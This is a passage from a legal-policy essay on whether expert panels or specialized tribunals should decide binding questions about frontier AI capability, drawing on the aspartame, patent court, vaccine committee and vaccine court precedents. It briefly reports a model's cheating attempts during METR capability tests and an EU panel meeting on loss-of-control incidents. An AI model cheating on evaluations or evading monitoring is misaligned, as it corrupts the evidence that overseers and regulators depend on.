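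These are ordinary scientific arguments, and Hayes may well have been right. The FDA still considers aspartame safe. In 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as possibly carcinogenic, on limited evidence about liver cancer, while another expert committee left the acceptable daily intake unchanged. But the legal test in 1981 was whether there was "reasonable certainty in the minds of competent scientists" that aspartame would do no harm. The three competent scientists the FDA had chosen for the board voted 3–0 against approval. UPI (1987) reported that three of the six members of the commissioner's own review team also thought Searle had not proved its case. GAO, Congress's auditor, found no evidence that anyone had pressured Hayes to approve aspartame.

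Jasanoff thinks the aspartame board failed as a guide to policy because it kept the science too far from the policy decision. She prefers the sulfites panel, which drafted a report, listened to industry and consumer groups, and changed its advice. Its recommendations met no serious opposition. This is a good argument for letting outsiders comment on a panel's draft, but weaker evidence that negotiation works better than a hearing, because sulfites were probably the easier case. Doctors had already reported reactions to sulfites in people, whereas the aspartame dispute depended on a few tumors in rats.

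### California's medical reviewers

California has given independent doctors final authority over disputed treatment for injured workers since 2013. The worker's doctor asks the employer's insurer to approve treatment. If a doctor working for the insurer refuses or reduces the request, the worker normally has 30 days to ask for independent medical review. The state's contractor, Maximus Federal Services, assigns the case to another doctor, who reads the records without examining the worker, applies the state's treatment guidelines, and decides whether the treatment is medically necessary. Employers pay for the reviews, and the reviewers' names stay secret.

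The losing side can appeal to the state's Workers' Compensation Appeals Board, but only with clear and convincing evidence of a serious fault, such as fraud, a conflict of interest, or a factual mistake that is obvious without expertise. If the appeal succeeds, a different reviewer takes the case. The statute forbids any judge, including those on higher courts, from making a contrary finding on medical necessity.

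The California Department of Industrial Relations' *DIR, DWC releases Independent Medical Review (IMR) report for 2025* (2026) counts 201,037 applications and 152,351 decision letters, about 417 letters a day. Reviewers took six to seven days on average after receiving all the records. Young and Bullis (2026), in *Independent Medical Review Trends and Outcomes*, found that the number of letters rose for the third year in a row, to its highest level since 2019.

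Workers usually lose these reviews. Reviewers overturned 10.2% of refusals in 2025, down from 12.7% in 2024. The 2024 rate was the highest since the program began, according to WorkCompCentral's *IMR Applications, UR Uphold Rate Both Increase in 2025* (2026). CWCI, a research institute supported by insurers and large employers, examined 1.57 million letters going back to 2015 and found that reviewers had upheld close to 90% of refusals. This could mean that insurers mostly refuse treatment for good reason. But the insurer's doctor and the reviewer apply the same state guidelines, so they will also tend to agree when the guidelines are wrong.

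Workers have challenged the system in court and mostly failed. Frances Stevens, who had been in severe pain since a 1997 foot injury, argued that the legislature could not take these decisions away from judges. In *Stevens v. Workers' Compensation Appeals Board* (2015), a state appeals court disagreed, because California's constitution gives the legislature almost complete power over workers' compensation. But the court sent one part of her case back, because the appeals board had wrongly believed it could not examine the reviewer's conclusion that help from a home aide did not count as medical treatment.

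Another appeals court ruled in 2016 that a reviewer's decision is still binding when it comes after the legal deadline. In 2018, in *Zuniga v. Workers' Compensation Appeals Board*, the judges held that a worker had no right to learn the reviewers' names. However, the appeals board has ruled that if the insurer misses its own deadline for answering the doctor's request, a workers' compensation judge decides whether the treatment is necessary, even though these judges may not question a reviewer's medical opinion.

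California's legislature could hand the medical question to a reviewer partly because the state settles most of the policy beforehand. A state official adopts the treatment guidelines through a public process, and they determine how much evidence a treatment needs. The reviewer applies them to one patient. The state also has plenty of doctors to choose from, and a mistake usually affects one person. An AI panel would have few neutral experts to choose from and might decide whether millions of people could use a model, so a court would probably require more procedure. Anonymous reviewers would be especially hard to defend, since a developer would want to know whether any of them had worked for a rival.

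### What *Braidwood* allows

Congress could not simply copy California's system for federal decisions, because the US Constitution's Appointments Clause applies to federal officers, not state ones. The Supreme Court explained how a federal panel can bind other people in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (June 2025).

Braidwood, a Texas business whose owner objected on religious grounds to covering drugs that prevent HIV, challenged the Preventive Services Task Force. The president had not nominated the task force's members and the Senate had not confirmed them, yet their grades imposed costs on insurers and employers nationwide. A federal appeals court agreed that the members held too much power for officers who had not been appointed that way. The government argued that the Secretary of Health and Human Services supervised them.

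The statute made that argument difficult, because it requires the members and their recommendations to be independent and, as far as practicable, free from political pressure. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for six justices, held that the members could exercise independent judgment and still answer to the Secretary. The Secretary could remove them at will, and could review and block a recommendation before it took effect, since insurers have at least a year before they must begin paying. The members were therefore inferior officers, whom a department head may appoint. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the three dissenters, argued that Congress had never given the Secretary the power to appoint them.

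The ruling preserved the insurers' duty to pay by confirming that the Secretary controls the experts. Ten days later, Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. postponed the task force's July meeting. He had dismissed every member of the government's main vaccine advisory committee the month before.

A federal AI panel on this model could bind developers but not the Secretary of Commerce. If it found that GPT-5.6 Sol was under the 40-hour line, the Secretary could set the finding aside, or replace the scientists and ask the new panel. Congress could require the Secretary to respond to the panel in writing, but then the panel would work much like the EPA's clean air committee, and a court would review the Secretary's response. If Congress instead required the Senate to confirm the members, they could decide without the Secretary's approval, but a confirmation fight over frontier AI could leave seats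 empty for months.

### The European panel

The EU's AI Act set up an official panel whose work includes judging what AI models can do. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) announced the search for members in June 2025, and the Commission appointed 60 people on June 1, 2026, for renewable two-year terms. They advise the EU's AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose models, including how to classify and test them.

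The membership rules are meant to balance expertise with representation. The European Commission's (2025) call for candidates reserved at least four-fifths of the seats for nationals of the EU and of associated European countries. No country may have more than three members, and the Commission preferred the underrepresented gender among equally qualified candidates. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists all 60 members, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair. Ten come from outside Europe's single market and Switzerland, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, an American who used to work at OpenAI.

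Under the AI Act, panel members must be independent of every company that provides AI systems or models, and may not take instructions from anyone. They serve in a personal capacity, sign a confidentiality declaration, and publish their interests. Most work in universities. These rules deal better with current jobs than with past ones. One member, Hjalmar Wijk, has worked for METR, whose tests a panel on AI capability would often have to assess. He would understand those tests better than almost anyone, but a developer could reasonably ask him to step aside.

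The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the test for systemic risk. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model, or classify it as one with systemic risk, but the act does not require it to do any of these. The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf.

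EU case law might give an alert more force than the act does. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), a drug company challenged the EU's ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, which the EU had imposed although its scientific committee saw no immediate risk. The court upheld the ban, holding that the EU's institutions may depart from a scientific committee's opinion but must explain why with reasoning of at least the same scientific level. If the court treated a qualified alert in the same way, the Commission would have to give reasons of that level before taking the opposite view.

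The panel has had little time to test any of this. It held a special meeting on October 9, 2026, about incidents in which developers lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models do, and AI systems that improve themselves. The Commission's page on the panel, updated on November 5, mentions no qualified alert.

### Can anyone separate the facts from the values?

Kantrowitz's plan depends on separating facts from values, as does any panel whose answer is final. Officials lose no legitimate power by accepting the panel's answer if it covers only facts. But if the answer includes a choice about how much risk is acceptable, the scientists are making policy, and voters cannot remove them.

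Mazur thought the separation was easy in practice. His experiments dealt with questions such as whether the chemicals at Love Canal, a polluted neighborhood in New York State, had made residents ill, which people could discuss without agreeing on what the government owed the residents. Cranor (1993), in *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions*, replied that the answer to such a question often depends on a policy choice even when the question does not. Two scientists can look at the same number of illnesses in the same number of people and disagree on whether the study is positive because they require different levels of statistical confidence. Choosing that level is a policy choice because a stricter standard avoids more false alarms but misses more real dangers.

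Both are partly right, as the 40-hour permit shows. Anyone can understand the question of whether a model's time horizon exceeds 40 hours without having a view on AI regulation. But for GPT-5.6 Sol, the answer depends on how the panel scores the cheating attempts and how certain the panel must be. The table uses METR's estimates and 95% intervals.

| Scoring of cheating attempts | Permit only if the whole interval is above 40 hours | Permit if the best estimate is above 40 hours | Permit unless the whole interval is below 40 hours |
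|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | No (interval starts at 5) | No (11.3) | Too close to call (interval ends at about 40) |
| Left out | No (interval starts at 13) | Yes (71) | Yes (interval ends at 11,400) |
| As successes | Unknown, since METR gave no interval | Yes (over 270) | Yes (interval would have to reach past 270) |

The scientists could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the model needs a permit. A science court would publish all the numbers and nothing more, which is roughly what METR did. Cranor warns that a report without any policy judgments may be nearly unintelligible to non-specialists, and it would be little help to an official who has to grant or refuse a permit. A binding panel that had to say yes or no would have to choose a row and a column of the table, and that choice would set how much risk the country accepts.

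If legislators, or an agency acting under their instructions, first chose the row and column, a panel could give a binding answer, as California's doctors do under the state's guidelines. Technical disputes would remain, such as whether the testers misclassified an honest solution as cheating, or gave the model poor instructions or too little time. The panel might also question METR's estimates of how long humans need for the longest tasks.

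An error in those estimates directly affects the result. In METR's formula, the chance of success depends on task length divided by the horizon, so if every task takes a person 20% less time than METR assumed, the horizon also falls by 20%. A model measured at 48 hours would drop to 38.4 hours and no longer need the permit. How long a task takes a skilled programmer doesn't depend on anyone's view of risk, and the panel could settle the matter by timing more people, if the deadline allowed.

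The panel would still have to make a value judgment about when it had tested enough. Another week of testing might reveal a hidden ability, but it would also delay a product or leave a dangerous one in use. Scientists cannot say how much delay is worth accepting for a given gain in accuracy, so the statute would need to set a time limit and perhaps a minimum amount of testing.

It would also have to provide for the answer "nobody can tell", which Mazur expected to be the most common. Under the food additive law that governed aspartame, Searle had to prove safety, so unresolved doubt was supposed to keep the sweetener off the market. At a hearing under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary has the burden of proof, although "adequate evidence" may be easy to produce. METR regarded none of its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as robust, and a careful panel might well say the same. In that case,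 the developer would need a permit if it had to prove that its model was under 40 hours, but could sell the model without one if the agency had to prove that it was over.

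## Would a tribunal for AI disputes be captured by the companies or by the government?

If the evidence about a model often supports more than one answer, the result of an appeal will depend partly on who hears it and whose arguments they are used to accepting. Opponents of specialized courts have worried about capture for more than a century. An AI tribunal might favor the few companies that build frontier models or the government that restricts them, and some rules that protect it from the companies would make it easier for the government to control.

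### Why a single subject makes capture easier

A specialized court may be easier to capture through appointments. When courts across the country hear a subject, a group that wants friendlier rulings has to spread its money and influence over hundreds of judges, and it runs into other groups that care about the rest of those judges' work. *Specialized Adjudication* (Dreyfuss, 1990) explains that neither obstacle exists when a few judges decide only one subject. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a district judge in Washington would rarely hear a contested AI order, so OpenAI has little reason to care who fills a vacancy there, but it would care a great deal about who fills one of three seats on an AI court.

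Marc Galanter, a law professor, argued in 1974 that frequent litigants have an advantage over parties who go to court only once. They learn the judges' habits, and they can settle weak cases and wait for a strong one in which to argue for a change in the law. Dreyfuss thinks this advantage is greater in a specialized court, where frequent litigants are more likely to know every judge.

The judges' work may also narrow their views, as opponents of the Federal Circuit feared. They hear from the same lawyers and experts year after year, and any who came from the field probably still care what people in it think of them.

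The political scientist Lawrence Baum points out in *Judicial Specialization, Litigant Influence, and Substantive Policy* (1977) that both sides may influence a specialized court and their efforts may cancel out, leaving it biased toward neither. For one side to gain, it has to want the result more, organize better, or supply more of the judges.

### The patent lawyers' campaign

Baum tested the theory on the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, a five-member court that heard appeals from inventors whose applications the patent office had refused. Congress gave it this work in 1929 because another court had a backlog and this one had too little to do. Baum counted its decisions through 1975, compared its legal positions with those of generalist courts, and interviewed 21 people who had worked at the court or watched it closely.

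For its first quarter-century of hearing patent appeals, the court mostly agreed with the patent office. Presidents used its seats to reward politicians. Seven of the ten men who served between 1929 and 1956 had been members of Congress, and none had visible experience in patent law. Patent lawyers did not campaign for seats because they assumed the choices would always be political. They began to campaign under the Eisenhower administration, which was more open to lawyers' advice on judges. In 1956 the president appointed Giles Rich, a patent attorney who wanted to change the court's policies, and a second patent attorney joined in 1959.

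| Who wrote the court's opinion | Patent office fully reversed | Reversed or modified |
|---|---|---|
| Judges without patent backgrounds, 1950–56 | 13.9% | 24.3% |
| Patent attorneys, 1956–75 | 34.5% | 45.3% |
| Other judges, 1956–75 | 23.5% | 36.2% |

The judges who were not patent attorneys also became much more willing to overturn the office, which suggests that Rich and his allies persuaded some of their colleagues. Baum considered whether a 1952 patent statute explained the change, but rejected this because generalist courts applied the same statute without becoming friendlier to patents. He also saw no change in the applications, the appeals or the office's own policies.

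Disappointed inventors could go to the federal district court in Washington instead. Between 1961 and 1975 it upheld the patent office in 81% of such cases, excluding those decided by a retired patent court judge. Inventors noticed the difference and went from filing about equal numbers of cases in the two courts in 1960–61 to filing 148 in the patent court and 29 in the district court in 1974–75.

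Since inventors chose which court to use, the two courts may have received different kinds of cases, and Baum had no usable district court figures from before the late 1950s. The timing of the change is better evidence than the comparison between the courts. But Baum concluded only that specialization might make a difference. Patent lawyers were unusually united, and nobody else cared as much about who filled the specialized court's seats. The Federal Circuit, which took over that court's work in 1982, eventually lost most of its reputation for favoring patent owners.

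Seats on an AI court would attract more competition. Developers would want judges who distrust the government's tests, and groups worried about catastrophe would want judges who think the tests miss too much. The government could also use appointments to its advantage. Baum found no sign that the patent office tried to influence appointments, but a president choosing AI judges would be choosing the people who review his own Commerce Secretary's orders.

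### Railroads and taxpayers

Congress created the Commerce Court in 1910 to hear challenges to orders of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroad rates. Opponents predicted that the court would favor the railroads. The Supreme Court overturned several of the Commerce Court's important early rulings, and in January 1913 the Senate removed one of its five judges, Robert Archbald, for using his position to get business deals from railroads with cases before the court. Congress abolished the court later that year. According to Baum, this was partly because many members believed the court had favored the railroads.

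This is weaker evidence for the theory than its reputation suggests. The presiding judge, Martin Knapp, had been chairman of the commission, so the railroads had not packed the bench. Ordinary federal courts had also frustrated the commission for years before 1910 and might have ruled the same way. Congress planned to rotate the judges, who were to serve for up to five years before returning to other courts, but closed the court before rotation had much time to work. Archbald's removal shows that one judge was corrupt. That can happen on any court, though a company is more likely to cultivate a judge who hears its cases regularly.

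The US Tax Court has the opposite problem, because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is a party to every ordinary tax dispute there and most taxpayers appear once. On Galanter's theory, the court should lean toward the government. Tax lawyers have often accused it of doing so, and the IRS wins most of the cases that judges decide. But the two sides settle most disputes first, and many of the remaining taxpayers have no lawyer, so the win rate is a poor measure of bias. James Maule, a tax law professor, examined the accusations in *Instant Replay, Weak Teams, and Disputed Calls* (1999) and concluded that they did not hold up.

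Baum's data suggest one reason. Tax Court judges were overwhelmingly tax specialists, but they had come from private practice and from government in roughly equal numbers. Taxpayers can also pay the disputed tax first and sue for a refund in an ordinary court. If the Tax Court became badly biased, well-advised taxpayers with enough cash would start doing that, much as inventors left the district court. An AI tribunal with exclusive jurisdiction would lack this warning sign because the parties could not go to another court.

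### Dismissing the experts

The government often appoints an expert body's members, so it can capture the body more directly than a company can. Patent office directors have steered their judges by assigning panels and turning away cases. A cabinet secretary who wants faster results can replace all the members.

On June 9, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, whose recommendations help determine which vaccines insurers must cover. He cited their financial ties to drug companies and presented the dismissals as a remedy for industry capture. Two days later he announced the first replacements. By December, the new committee had voted to weaken the recommendations on COVID-19 vaccines and on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns.

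The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and on March 16, 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked 13 of the new members from serving. Murphy (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, compared their careers with the committee's charter, which calls for expertise in vaccines and immunization. Of the 15 people then on the committee, he found six with no relevant vaccine expertise in the record and three more with too little. Selecting members had historically taken about two years, but Kennedy took less than four months.

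The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires such committees to be "fairly balanced". Murphy concluded that the new one probably was not, and that Kennedy had acted arbitrarily by ignoring the government's own selection rules without explanation. He did not decide the separate claim of undue influence, which is closer to what people mean by capture. The order did not reinstate the 17 dismissed members.

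The government appealed only the part of the order on the 13 appointments. At the hearing on October 6, Chief Judge David Barron said the order did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified, and that it was "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address". Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) also reports the government's argument that appointing any new members would bring it back to court. Barron's concern about the order's scope was reasonable, because by Murphy's own count four of the 13 had meaningful vaccine experience.

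The committee has not met since December 2025. *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* (tdefender, 2026) reports that the health department was looking for new nominees in late October while the appeal was pending. It is a newsletter from Children's Health Defense, which Kennedy used to lead. *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes a 63-year-old man who paid $40 for a newly approved flu vaccine because, he said, his insurer would not cover it without the committee's recommendation.

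Kennedy had a precedent for replacing a whole panel. Malone and Malone (2026), in *ACIP Goes Back to Court*, point out that President Biden's EPA administrator removed the members of two scientific committees in 2021, including the clean air committee, and that a federal court rejected a challenge. Robert Malone has a stake in this argument because he is one of the 13 people Murphy blocked, but the comparison suggests that courts object more readily to unqualified replacements than to mass dismissals.

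For an AI tribunal, the delay matters as much as the ruling. Murphy's order came nine months after the dismissals, and after three contested votes, and it left the country with no working committee. If a Commerce Secretary dismissed an AI board's members and a court then blocked their successors, nobody would be left to hear a developer's objections, and any order against the developer's model could stay in force.

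Fixed terms may not protect tribunal members from removal by the president. Congress has often protected board members by letting the president remove them only for good cause. But in May 2025, the Supreme Court let President Trump keep members of two such boards out of office while they sued. Federal judges appointed for life are much safer because only Congress can remove them, by impeachment.

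### Who is qualified to judge a frontier model

The companies in these cases would be repeat players more than patent applicants ever were. Baum found that in the 1971–72 term no private attorney appeared more than twice in the patent appeals he studied. Perhaps half a dozen American developers spend enough to train the most advanced AI models. If there were five appeals a year, each developer might come before the tribunal about once a year, with the same law firms and expert witnesses, and the government would appear in every case.

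Such a tribunal would depend on experts from a small group that has moved between developers, testing organizations and government. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. So did Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the US government's AI testing institute, and Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of its British counterpart. Their careers are not evidence that they favor OpenAI, and people who leave a developer over safety may be harsher on it than a stranger would be. But a developer or a critic could object to almost any qualified candidate.

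Experts may also have financial ties to developers. METR does not charge developers for evaluations but has accepted free model access and computing credits from them. Other testers, such as the security company Irregular, do paid work for developers. Former employees may still own shares in the company they left, and until May 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of vested equity if they refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the largest private philanthropic funders of AI safety research, was an early investor in Anthropic.

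Access to a developer's models may influence evaluators more than pay does. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may worry about being left out of the next round of testing. METR's agreement with OpenAI over GPT-5.6 Sol also gave the company a legal right to block some conclusions. A tribunal member who had been an evaluator and expected to return to testing would have the same worry about ruling against a developer. Congress could reduce this worry by giving testers a legal right to access.

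### The FRONTIER Act's rules for private verifiers

Under the House of Representatives' text of the July bill, the largest developers would have to give the private organizations that assess them timely access to unredacted materials, staff and systems. Developers could impose only narrow security and confidentiality rules, and each organization's report would have to describe any material limits on what it could see.

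The verifier must also prove its independence from the AI industry to get a license. It has to report its funding sources and check its staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. A senior official must certify that each report is free of such conflicts, and the Under Secretary for AI Security must revoke the license if a change compromises the organization's independence. GAO would report every year on whether verifiers are independent and whether there are enough of them.

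Separate rules cover the auditors who check whether a developer is following its own safety framework. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must list the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest.

These rules are sensible, but they leave one large gap because the developer still hires and pays the organization that judges it. Public companies choose their financial auditors the same way. A verifier that wanted to keep a wealthy client would have an incentive to be lenient, even if nobody mentioned the next contract. Fear of a lawsuit would do little to counter that incentive, because the bill would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The bill could instead have the Under Secretary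 assign verifiers and pay them from a fee on developers.

The rules also give the government more influence. The bill does not define independence from the industry, and a subordinate of the Secretary decides whether a verifier has lost it. Kennedy cited financial ties as his reason for dismissing 17 vaccine experts. The AI field is so small that a Secretary who disliked a verifier's findings could probably discover a tie to some AI company. The bill would not make the expert panels' advice on licenses binding.

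If Congress extended these rules to a tribunal, it would need to make them more precise. The statute could list disqualifying interests, such as owning shares in a developer or having worked for one in the past two years, and have a judge settle disputes about them. Congress should not leave the list to regulation, because the government could remove it. During the vaccine case, the government removed a regulation requiring advisory committees to have a written plan for balanced membership.

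### Rotation, terms and waiting periods

Most remedies for capture require many qualified people, and AI has few. Suppose six developers bring appeals and each expert has ties to two of them, spread at random. In about one appeal in five, a tribunal of five would have fewer than three members with no ties to the developer appealing. A tribunal of nine would have that problem less than 1% of the time, but it would need nine experts willing to serve. A former Google employee might also gain from a ruling against OpenAI, but if ties to a rival disqualified members too, nobody in this example could hear any of the appeals.

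A waiting period between working for a developer and joining the tribunal would leave new members with outdated knowledge. If frontier time horizons keep growing at their recent pace, a member who had waited two years would have direct experience only of models whose time horizon was about a hundredth of the current one. A wait after leaving the tribunal would avoid this problem, but it might deter candidates who would have to give up a developer's salary for longer, so Congress might have to pay them during the wait.

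Rotation and fixed terms make members less familiar with litigants, but short terms can make them think about their next job. Baum noted that judges on the specialized federal courts generally showed no interest in private work after leaving the bench, and most had life tenure. An AI researcher appointed for three years would almost certainly need another job, and the developers pay best. Renewable terms create similar pressure to please the government. The best compromise may be a single term of six or seven years, though few members would keep up with the technology for that long without regular training.

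Drawing panels by lot makes it harder to steer a case, but it cannot correct a biased pool. If five of nine members lean toward the government, a random panel of three will have a pro-government majority about 60% of the time. An official who picks the panel could get that majority every time. Random selection also costs little and needs no extra experts.

Academics have weaker ties to developers than most evaluators do, and they can return to a university job when their term ends. Some still get research grants or computing credits from AI companies, and many have former students working at those companies. They tend to have less experience with the newest models, since developers decide who sees those before release. A panel with one academic, one former evaluator and one lawyer would have a wider range of outlooks than a panel of three evaluators, even if each member had some conflict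 to disclose.

Dreyfuss argues that when a specialized court changes the law, observers often cannot tell whether its judges understood the subject better than others or an interest group had won them over. People who agree with the group will see the change as a benefit. No appointment rule can remove this difficulty, so she recommends specialized courts only where the public broadly agrees on the policy behind the law. Americans do not yet agree on how much risk from AI is acceptable, so by her test Congress should settle more of that question in the statute before it creates a court.

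### The tilt of ordinary courts

Defenders of a tribunal can reply that ordinary courts also tilt, usually toward the agency. The early patent court that Baum studied is a good example, because its judges had no technical training and little contact with the field. He attributes their rulings to a habit of deferring to agencies, which was stronger because the subject was technical and agreeing with experts was safe. The generalist district court in Washington deferred similarly. Either court would have readily upheld a captured agency's decisions.

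But generalist judges did not defer to the patent office when someone gave them a reason to doubt it. In infringement suits, a company accused of copying an invention could argue that the office should never have granted the patent. Between 1931 and 1973, district courts invalidated about 60% of the patents they ruled on, and appeals courts about 70%. These judges heard a skeptical account of patents that neither side offered in the specialized court, where both the inventors and the office broadly supported the patent system.

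AI appeals could have the same gap when Commerce clears a model too easily, because the developer will not object. Both a generalist court and an expert tribunal would need a party with the right to argue that the department was too lenient, such as a public advocate with access to the test results.

The vaccine case also offers some reassurance that generalist judges can check appointees' qualifications. Murphy did not have to understand vaccines, because he could compare each member's career with the charter's written requirements. Retsef Levi, one of the appointees he blocked, told Children's Health Defense's publication that he did not understand how a judge could think himself qualified to assess the members' expertise. A judge could likewise compare an AI hearing officer's background and investments with the statute's requirements, if the statute set them.

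## Would the losing side and the public accept a specialized tribunal's rulings?

Retsef Levi had to stop serving on the vaccine committee whether or not he thought the judge was qualified to block him, because the losing side must obey a court or face penalties. Acceptance is harder to get than legal authority. A company accepts a ruling if it complies without trying to have the court or tribunal that issued it abolished or ignored. The public accepts a ruling if most people treat the question as settled, including many who wanted a different answer.

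People may accept a decision they dislike because the procedure was fair, because the decision-makers explained it publicly, had no stake in the result or understood the subject well, or because voters can remove whoever is responsible. No appeal body does well on all five. Life tenure makes federal judges independent, but it also means voters can't remove them. A panel of evaluators would know more about AI than any judge, but many of its members would have ties to a developer. Published reasons help only if outsiders can follow them, and Diane Wood expects specialists to become harder to follow.

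### Does a fair hearing make losers comply?

For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), psychologist Tom Tyler's team interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone about their dealings with the police and courts, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People's respect for the authorities depended more on whether they thought officials had treated them fairly than on whether they had won.

Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) tested how the chance to speak affects whether people think a process is fair. They gave students a task and a target. Some students gave their views before the experimenter set the target, some only after hearing that it was final, and some not at all. The first group rated the process fairest, but the second group rated it fairer than the third did, even though nothing they said could change the target. Officials could exploit this by holding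 hearings that make a process seem fairer without affecting the decision.

*Individual and Corporate Dispute Resolution* (1993), by Lind and colleagues, examined lawsuits that federal courts had sent to arbitration, where either side could reject the award and demand a trial. Businesses as well as individuals were more likely to accept the award if they thought the hearing was fair. The sums in such cases were modest, though, and a developer with billions of dollars at stake has far more reason to keep fighting.

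Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) doubt that fair procedure does much to increase acceptance when people care about the result. In their experiments, some with invented scenarios and some with real decisions, fair procedure made people more likely to accept a decision, but acceptance depended far more on whether they got the outcome they wanted.

### The vaccine court

In the 1980s, lawsuits over a whooping cough vaccine drove all but one of its manufacturers from the market, according to CBS News' *Vaccine court* (2025). Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation program. A family files its claim against the health secretary instead of the manufacturer, and a tax on each dose pays for the awards.

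Eight lawyers called special masters decide claims in the vaccine court. The judges of the US Court of Federal Claims appoint them for four-year terms. No statute requires them to have medical training, so the vaccine court is a specialized court but not an expert tribunal. A claimant must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury. The loser has 30 days to ask a Court of Federal Claims judge to review the decision, and the judge applies a test much like arbitrary-and-capricious review. The losing side then has 60 days to appeal to the Federal Circuit.

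By 2002 many families were claiming that vaccines had caused their children's autism. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims combined the claims, which eventually passed 5,600, in the Omnibus Autism Proceeding, and the families' lawyers chose test cases. Three tested the theory that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine caused autism in combination with thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative in other vaccines. Three more tested the theory that thimerosal alone caused it. The court's *The Autism Proceedings* reports that the first three cases involved 28 expert witnesses and 939 medical articles, compared with about ten articles in a typical claim.

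All six families lost, three in February 2009 and three in March 2010. A main dispute in the first group was over a Dublin laboratory's report of measles virus in the gut of one of the children, Michelle Cedillo. Measles virus carries its genes as RNA, which the test must convert to DNA before it can detect the virus. Stephen Bustin, an expert on the method, testified that the laboratory got positive results even when it skipped the conversion, a sign that it was detecting contamination. Special Master George Hastings, a lawyer, could follow this once an opposing expert had explained it. HarrisMartin's *Federal Court Finds No Connection Between Thimerosal and Autism* recounts that in one of the thimerosal cases, Special Master Denise Vowell found that the family's experts had not shown how "exquisitely small amounts of mercury" in vaccines could do harm that much larger amounts from other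 sources did not.

The losing families mostly stayed within the system. The first three each asked for review, and three different judges upheld the decisions. Two then appealed to the Federal Circuit and lost in 2010. None of the thimerosal families appealed. The rulings did not formally end the other claims, but by January 2011 the lawyers' steering committee had dissolved and the court could no longer find many of the claimants, according to Left Brain Right Brain's *Are you a petitioner in the Omnibus Autism Proceeding?* (2011). A few carried on, including Brian Hooker, who pressed the thimerosal theory until Hastings (2016) rejected his claim in *Hooker v. Secretary of Health and Human Services*. Hooker later became the chief scientist of Children's Health Defense.

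The rulings did much less to settle public opinion. Gallup has asked the same question since 2015.

| Year | Vaccines cause autism | Vaccines do not | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 6% | 41% | just over half |
| 2024 | 13% | 36% | about half |
| 2026 | 16% | at most 46% | 38% |

The first two rows come from Gallup and the last from WWNR's *More Americans call childhood vaccines extremely important, Gallup finds* (2026). The share who believe in the link has more than doubled, though fewer people are unsure. These polls cannot show how the rulings affected opinion, because the first was taken five years after them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asks the question differently and finds less doubt. In August 2026, 68% called the link false, down from 74% in 2021.

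Kirkland, in *Assessing the Effectiveness of the U.S. Vaccine Injury Compensation Court* (2016), argues that the court prevented a worse outcome, because juries would probably otherwise have heard some of the thimerosal suits before researchers finished the safety studies. She also finds that many of the delays critics complain about occurred because both sides agreed to wait for research. Cases in Italy support her argument about early verdicts. Courts in Rimini in 2012 and Milan in 2014 each found that vaccines had caused a child's autism, after the judges' own experts endorsed the link and government lawyers offered little defense. Appeals courts overturned both rulings, but *Giving Bad Science the Stamp of Approval* describes the social impact of the original rulings as enormous.

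A tribunal hearing an AI case could not take as long as the vaccine court, whose first autism rulings came more than six years after the proceeding began. The vaccine court can also pay a doubtful claim at little cost to anyone, and Kirkland reports that between a quarter and nearly half of claimants have succeeded. An AI tribunal has no fund for such payments, although it could sometimes soften a ruling by allowing a model under conditions.

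The government won the autism cases but later changed its position. After the first rulings, HHS's *Statement from the Department of Health and Human Services* affirmed that careful reviews had found no association between vaccines and autism. On November 19, 2025, under Kennedy, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its website to call the claim that vaccines do not cause autism "not evidence-based". In the Annenberg poll, 55% of adults preferred the pediatricians' statement that studies have found no credible link, and 18% preferred the CDC's new wording (International Business Times, *Most Americans Reject Vaccine-Autism Link, New Poll Finds*, 2026).

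Kennedy can also change the results of future claims without asking the special masters to reconsider anything. The law presumes that a vaccine caused an injury if the injury is on an official table and began within a set time. The Defender's *Lawyers Threaten to Sue HHS Unless RFK Jr. Amends Vaccine Injury Table*, from Children's Health Defense, reports that in September 2025 he suggested adding symptoms commonly associated with autism to the table. If he did, families could win without proving causation, which the Cedillos could not prove. He has since removed at least four of the nine members of the commission that advises on the program. His department also hired the law firm of Andrew Downing, who represented hundreds of claimants, to advise on overhauling the program.

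A claimant's acceptance of a tribunal can also depend on a lawyer whom the tribunal does not control. A family that leaves the program may sue the manufacturer in an ordinary court, and KFF Health News' *Teen never got his day in vaccine court* (2026) reports that Downing urged a Florida mother, Melanie Bostic, to do so. She refused, he withdrew, and the vaccine court eventually dismissed her claim. She blames him for steering her away from the program.

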